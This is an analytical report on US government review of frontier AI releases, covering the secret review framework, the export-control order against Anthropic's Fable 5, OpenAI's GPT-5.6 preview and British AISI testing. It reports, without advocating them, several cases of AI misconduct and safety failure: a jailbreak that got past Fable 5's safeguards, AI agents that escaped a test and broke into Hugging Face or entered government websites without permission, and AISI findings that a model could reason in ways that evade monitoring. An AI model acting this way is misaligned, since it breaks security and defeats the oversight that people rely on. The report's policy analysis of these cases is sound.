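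The leak doesn't make clear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff. Limiting their access would address the risk that a company's use of an unreleased model does harm. But the limit would come late, as it would have for Mythos Preview, because officials want models that are nearly ready for launch.

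The framework excludes open-weight models, even though developers can't withdraw them after release as they can closed models. One practical reason is that the framework is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that such a framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and that restricting their use in America is a separate fight. That doesn't explain the exclusion of American open models, whose developers might well cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition. Nvidia may also have had some influence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, and its staff attended the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*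 (2026). There is no public evidence that Huang asked for the exclusion.

### The attempts to get it published

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but wanted Trump to publish the review's standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was writing AI legislation without having seen them.

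Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued. It had asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, sought the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the criteria for giving access to models. It did not seek the classified benchmark or threshold.

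The government answered on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the letter and the accompanying index, reports that the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, and another is the draft order of 24 May, the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the review. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

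The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security. By statute, this exemption applies only to properly classified information, so its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document since then, or regard parts of it as classified because they refer to the benchmark. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by 6 November.

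The index lists messages naming trusted partners from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was clearing partners for a covered model before it had finished the rules. The government said it withheld the names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The joint choice of partners therefore seems to start with the developer's own customers, which gives large customers an advantage over a volunteer who maintains important software but isn't a customer.

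The framework was still secret in early November. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes related guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October, which recommends ten practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The guidance advises developers on their own precautions and doesn't cover which models the government reviews, how it chooses partners or when a review ends.

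### The case for the NSA and for secrecy

The NSA is an obvious candidate for the job. Its staff work on both attack and defence, so they can judge whether an exploit would work in a real attack, while a civilian tester might know only that it worked in a laboratory. They also know from classified intelligence what foreign hackers can already do. This matters because a model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to attackers' existing abilities, which a test score alone doesn't measure.

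The civilian alternative is currently weak. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This is a reason to rely on the NSA for now, but Congress could pay for a better civilian office, and NSA specialists could advise that office without making the decision.

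The main objection to having the NSA decide is that it also wants to use the models. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. If the NSA, while reviewing a model, finds a software flaw that gives it a new way into foreign systems, it may be slow to tell the companies whose software is affected. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight, told Nolan that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Ropes & Gray also pointed out that foreign developers' own governments may object to their handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

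There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping its skill at similar attacks. Realistic tests may also contain unpatched vulnerabilities, and publishing those would directly help attackers.

This argument is weaker for the parts of the framework less closely tied to the tests. An exam board can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the questions secret. A foreign hacker would learn very little from knowing that the NSA looks for models that can take over a corporate network without human help, since companies and the British AISI already publish results on that kind of task. It's also hard to see how an attacker could use a deadline, a list of possible decisions or an appeal procedure. The government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security",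 but the public explanation does not show how releasing a seven-page description of a voluntary process would do so.

Secrecy also hinders safety work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy notes that the people now working on this problem can't tell whether the government's review tests for it.

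### Public thresholds and the example of encryption

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details secret. She cites export controls as a precedent for a more open system. For decades the United States has used published numerical limits to restrict exports of strong encryption and fast computers, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The Commerce Department's list, for example, covers common types of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, so a software company can compare its planned product with the limit before writing any code.

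The comparison is useful but imperfect, because developers cannot set a model's hacking ability as exactly as engineers set the length of a key. They discover it by testing the finished model, and the result depends partly on the tools and computing power the tester supplies. A public limit therefore has to use either a published test or something easier to measure.

The usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. A developer knows in advance how much computing its training will use. But De Mooy lists several ways this measure can be misleading: a company can arrange its training to stay just below the threshold, better methods can get the same ability from less computing, and cheap further training can add dangerous skills afterwards. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's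 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for oversight instead of individual models, because a system's abilities come from the model, its tools and its computing power together. This approach is simple to administer, but it would miss a new developer whose first model is dangerous.

De Mooy proposes using a public threshold only to select models for classified tests. This seems right. The threshold can be crude, because a harmless model selected by mistake only has to take a test. It can also be set low and updated often. Some developers will try to keep their models below it. If a developer does this by removing a model's hacking skill, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public is safer from cyberattacks. A developer who hides the skill is a bigger problem, which the classified tests are meant to catch.

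The case for public deadlines is even stronger, because a developer can't game them. De Mooy wants a maximum length for a review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a named legal power and gives its reasons. She also wants written explanations, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. Currently, a developer may lawfully release a model on day 31 but has to guess how officials would react.

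Automatic release could let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed. An emergency power to stop a release would address this, but the United States has none designed for that. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls are poorly suited to the task because they normally target defined uses, such as building a weapon, rather than access to a whole service. It recommends that Congress create a clear public process, because a later president could easily undo one that rests only on executive action.

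### Smaller developers

Small companies could gain from being left out of the framework. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, so they can release their models without waiting for officials. Nolan reported the view that this helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The White House also spoke to some smaller companies at the August meeting, according to Forlini's sources.

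But a small developer that is improving quickly needs to know when the exemption ends. A startup with enough money for six months might have a new model that is good at finding software flaws. If it has to wait 30 days for the government and another 30 for trusted partners, it loses a third of that time before it can sell the model to the general public. It could plan for the delay or borrow money to cover it if it knew the threshold. Because the threshold is secret, it may not learn that the model is covered until after training it. OpenAI and Google can sell older models while they wait, and their staff have already read the framework and commented on a draft.

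Peltzman's point about the costs of drug approval applies here. High-security storage, access logs and lawyers who can negotiate with the NSA cost about as much for a company with one model as for a company with ten. Publishing the framework would let a newcomer estimate these costs before deciding whether to compete, though it would not remove them.

Some open-weight developers told Nolan they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, even though the review is a security check and not a certificate of quality. A hospital might reasonably pick a reviewed model over an unreviewed one, and a developer whose model is outside the framework would have no way to get the same endorsement. Nobody has yet shown that customers are switching for this reason. Companies that work with open weights aren't sure whether they could submit a model for review.

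## The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, and withdrew it on 30 June. The order was compulsory, unlike the review under Executive Order 14409. No court ruled on whether it was lawful, and most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic.

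### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic explained at the launch on 9 June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had no filter on hacking requests, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. They had been using Mythos Preview, a separate model announced in April that the order did not name.

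Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not rule out every jailbreak, or method of getting past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, although the British AISI had made some progress in a short test. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that the government knew the launch was coming and did not object.

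Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Between the evening of Thursday 11 June and the next morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

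Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were (News Times 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them.

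On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the whole order four days later.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
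| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get access to Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone.

### Two accounts of the flaw

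The day after the order, Trump adviser David Sacks said that a tester trusted by both Anthropic and the government had defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the government issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. If he was right about the danger, officials had good reason to act fast. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as the strongest hacking model in the world, and anyone who learned the jailbreak could have used some of its hacking ability through an ordinary Fable 5 account.

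Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a flaw, and argued that applying the same standard to every leading developer would stop nearly all new releases.

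Anthropic gave more detail later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

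The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Anthropic accepts that a tester got past the safeguards, and its objection to a recall is consistent with Sacks's claim that the company wouldn't withdraw the model. It is harder to establish whether Amodei also refused to fix it, though Anthropic did train a new filter within the next two and a half weeks.

The public evidence on the flaw's seriousness favours Anthropic. Anyone with the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with named models, whereas officials have offered only descriptions. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, thought the model had worked as intended for cyberdefence, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic gave her the report but did not pay her. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

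CAISI's view is awkward for the government. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. He told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion correctly, either that opinion came after the order or the officials who issued the order had other reasons.

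The officials' worry was still reasonable. A partial jailbreak three days after launch is a good reason to look for a worse one, especially when British testers had already made some progress towards it. That would justify a pause of a few days for more testing, but it is a weaker justification for an open-ended order.

Officials also disagreed about what would end the order, so it was unclear what Anthropic had to do. Sacks said a repair would be enough. An unnamed official had told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security apparatus, perhaps in a few weeks. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

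### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining it (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the passage). Anthropic published its own list on 30 June:

- The government gets expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the tests.
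- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, shows them its threat reports before publication, and takes part in the new vulnerability clearinghouse.
- It sets up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supplies computing power for government testing.
- It works with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

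Anthropic also installed the new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests as well.

It's unclear how many of these commitments were conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and nothing in it requires the company to wait for approval before a release. But the first promise covers every area relevant to national security, which is wider than the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is a much vaguer aim than fixing a jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his formal reason for withdrawing the controls, which was a new evaluation of the risk that the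 models would be diverted.

### How export-control law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

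An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a California company shows controlled source code to an engineer from India who is in the United States on a work visa, the company has exported the code to India under the deemed-export rule. The rule would not apply if the engineer had a green card, because the regulations treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

BIS usually publishes new restrictions, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Kessler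 told the House committee that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking ability gives this concern a factual basis. But the second provision covers only specified countries, while the order covered all foreigners, including civilians from countries such as Canada.

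### Weights, outputs and remote use

Even if the government has a valid ground for control, an export control applies only if something is exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous material the model can produce, and any use of the running model. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and he thought the legal authority was plausible.

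Export-control law applies most clearly to the models' weights, because they are the technology itself and sending a copy abroad is plainly an export. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, and might shut out the engineers who could repair the flaw. The weights were also not on the control list in June 2026. A Biden-era rule would have added them, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 on the grounds that it would have "stifled American innovation".

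It is less certain that the law covers dangerous outputs. If a model's answer contains information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner might count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models, not on particular answers, and never identified the controlled items those answers would help to build. The theory also depends on whether Fable 5's filters stop dangerous answers, which is disputed. If they do, the answers foreign users receive would not contain controlled technology.

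The order's coverage of all remote use is its most far-reaching part and the one that fits existing law least. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without giving them the technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on the bureau's website. BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release of it. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

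The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving access starts to look like transferring technology. That is a reason to limit bulk use, but not to require a licence for a single question.

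In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Without that power, a company barred from buying an advanced American chip might still rent time on one over the internet. Rozenshtein says the House acted because export controls had not traditionally covered software used remotely, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS still lacks the authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubtful point. The bill and the bureau's own three opinions together make the broadest reading of the order look weak.

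The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, a legal-technology startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing Fable 5. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. The department therefore kept the disputed power without having to defend it in court.

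That power now gives developers a reason to join the voluntary framework. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company thinking of ignoring the executive order's process was now aware of them. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to weigh the chance of receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. Even with a good legal argument, it could have its product off the market while the lawsuit runs.

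Export-control law allowed a more even-handed option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification for models above stated technical limits. Every developer could then see the limits, and the department would have to apply them to all developers.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the letter arrived. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps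 use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal label, which normally applies to foreign adversaries, followed on 3 March. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it publicly, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

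The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the two resulting lawsuits had opposite outcomes. In one, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was running it. Lin also thought the officials hadn't acted as if they were really afraid. The day after the label became final, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract.

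On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two to one. The majority reasoned that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might add others that block work the Pentagon considers necessary, so a supplier's safety features can count as evidence of risk even if it intends no harm.

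The split leaves Anthropic partly excluded. Lin's injunction stands, but the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Other federal agencies may still buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted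 that it would probably agree.

### Protection or retaliation

Because of this history, many people saw the June order as further punishment. Hegseth encouraged this view by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about those skills. The letter's secrecy and the thin evidence also resemble what Lin later found in the Pentagon case.

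Still, her ruling concerned the actions of February and March, and several facts suggest that the June order was not meant to damage Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Officials had let the launch go ahead, and they tried persuasion before they sent the letter. They lifted the order within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its filter. The administration could have kept Fable 5 off the market for much longer if it had wanted to damage the company, and by August it was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive government work. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, so officials' concern soon extended beyond Anthropic.

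Most likely, a real security scare prompted the order, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic were less willing to believe that the flaw was minor, though outsiders cannot confirm this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. If so, the order was a licensing decision made without a standard, and the earlier dispute made its motive impossible to judge. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute, a power Amodei had called for days earlier. If the government had published criteria, Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 met them, and officials could have responded to accusations of revenge by showing which test it failed.

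### Foreign customers

The order's motive mattered less to foreign customers than its speed. A company in Toronto or Munich that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model within hours, because of a letter it could not read and a dispute it had no part in. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that this caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. Competitors tried to profit from it. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate.

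These examples are better evidence of what sellers thought would attract customers than of what customers did. Z.ai must have finished most of its model before 12 June, so the order could have affected little more than Z.ai's advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By their account, these models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, so the figures don't show that customers left Anthropic because of the order.

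A careful foreign buyer would still have reason to keep using the best American model while preparing to switch to another at short notice. Those preparations cost money and make the customer easier for the American company to lose. Governments and operators of power or water systems have more to lose from a sudden cut-off, and Anthropic had added many such foreign organisations to Project Glasswing only ten days before the order. When the government eased the order on 26 June, selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still working with the government on when its international partners could regain access.

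## GPT-5.6, later releases and the exclusion of British testers

Officials next restricted a launch by OpenAI, this time before the release. On Wednesday 24 June 2026, Sam Altman told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The preview began on 26 June, the same day Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

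### The request over GPT-5.6

Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked for access to the model. Executive Order 14409 gives the leading role to other agencies, and officials were restricting the launch five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so.

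OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which need not mean that officials approved each one. The records the government withheld in October fit Altman's version better, because the government's messages naming cleared partners begin the day before the preview. But the earliest of those messages could also concern Mythos 5.

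Altman publicly called the request "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

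The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 20 partners got the models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The preview covered the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so it is hard to see how delaying Terra helped the public. A possible reason for the delay is that all three versions got better at writing exploits when they had more time to reason.

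Sol itself was a more plausible worry. It was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete exploit. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety rules.

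Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Those 12 days were well short of the 30 in the executive order, and the partners had the model throughout. But they were also fewer than the two weeks that maintainers took, on average, to patch the serious flaws Anthropic reported. At that rate, maintainers would have patched many of the flaws found in the preview only after the public had the model.

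The timing also affected competition. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, so for at least a week Anthropic could sell its best public model to everyone while OpenAI could not. There is no sign that officials intended this.

### Later releases

Much less is known about the reviews after July. The table lists the publicly known outside testers and any delay the government requested.

| Model and launch date | Outside testers before launch | Delay requested by the government |
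|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | US government, AISI, private testers | None before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, 26 June (preview) | Two White House offices asked for access; results unknown | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Reportedly US organisations, but not AISI | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | AISI and the security company Irregular; US government not established | Not established |
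| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established |

A senior US official told Politico in September that testing in the US first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. If so, the government probably reviewed most of these models. Outsiders still can't work out how long each review took, because they don't know when it began or whether the company would otherwise have launched sooner.

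GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, and the company had slowed its release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which the model tried to attack a browser while experts supervised but gave no advice. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

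Astra was clearly the more dangerous model, yet only GPT-5.6 is known to have waited at the government's request. Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI mentioned no government request in its *Safety overview* (2026) of the launch. Officials may have reviewed Astra during the company's own slowdown, without adding a visible delay. They may also have trusted the stronger safeguards or asked for less.

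OpenAI delayed its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

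OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, so it had a reason to look responsible. But delaying a flagship model is costly, which suggests the decision was not only for show. A government test of hacking skill could also easily miss the fault, because a model can be more likely than its predecessor to break into computers unprompted without being any better at it.

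### What the British institute does

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. He had met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind earlier that year, and recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even them (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. Its staff measure what a model can do, try to break its safeguards and tell the developer what they find, often before release. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

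AISI had worked alongside the Americans before, when it and CAISI both helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses in their systems. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of very few organisations that had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

In January a British member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests. The lack of a public British result is therefore weak evidence that AISI did not test a model.

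AISI's work on Astra illustrates what a second government can contribute. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with an estimated time horizon of 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, though it did not test whether Astra actually does so. These findings matter a great deal to anyone relying on such monitoring, but have little to do with the cyber threshold in the American order.

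### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1, a public version of the same model with more safeguards. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI could presumably still study Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but that version's safeguards block some hacking requests that testers would want to try.

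British officials feared that this was the start of a trend. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting, some suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, though nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic declined to comment. It had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

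That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee about the exclusion. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested Astra before release and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

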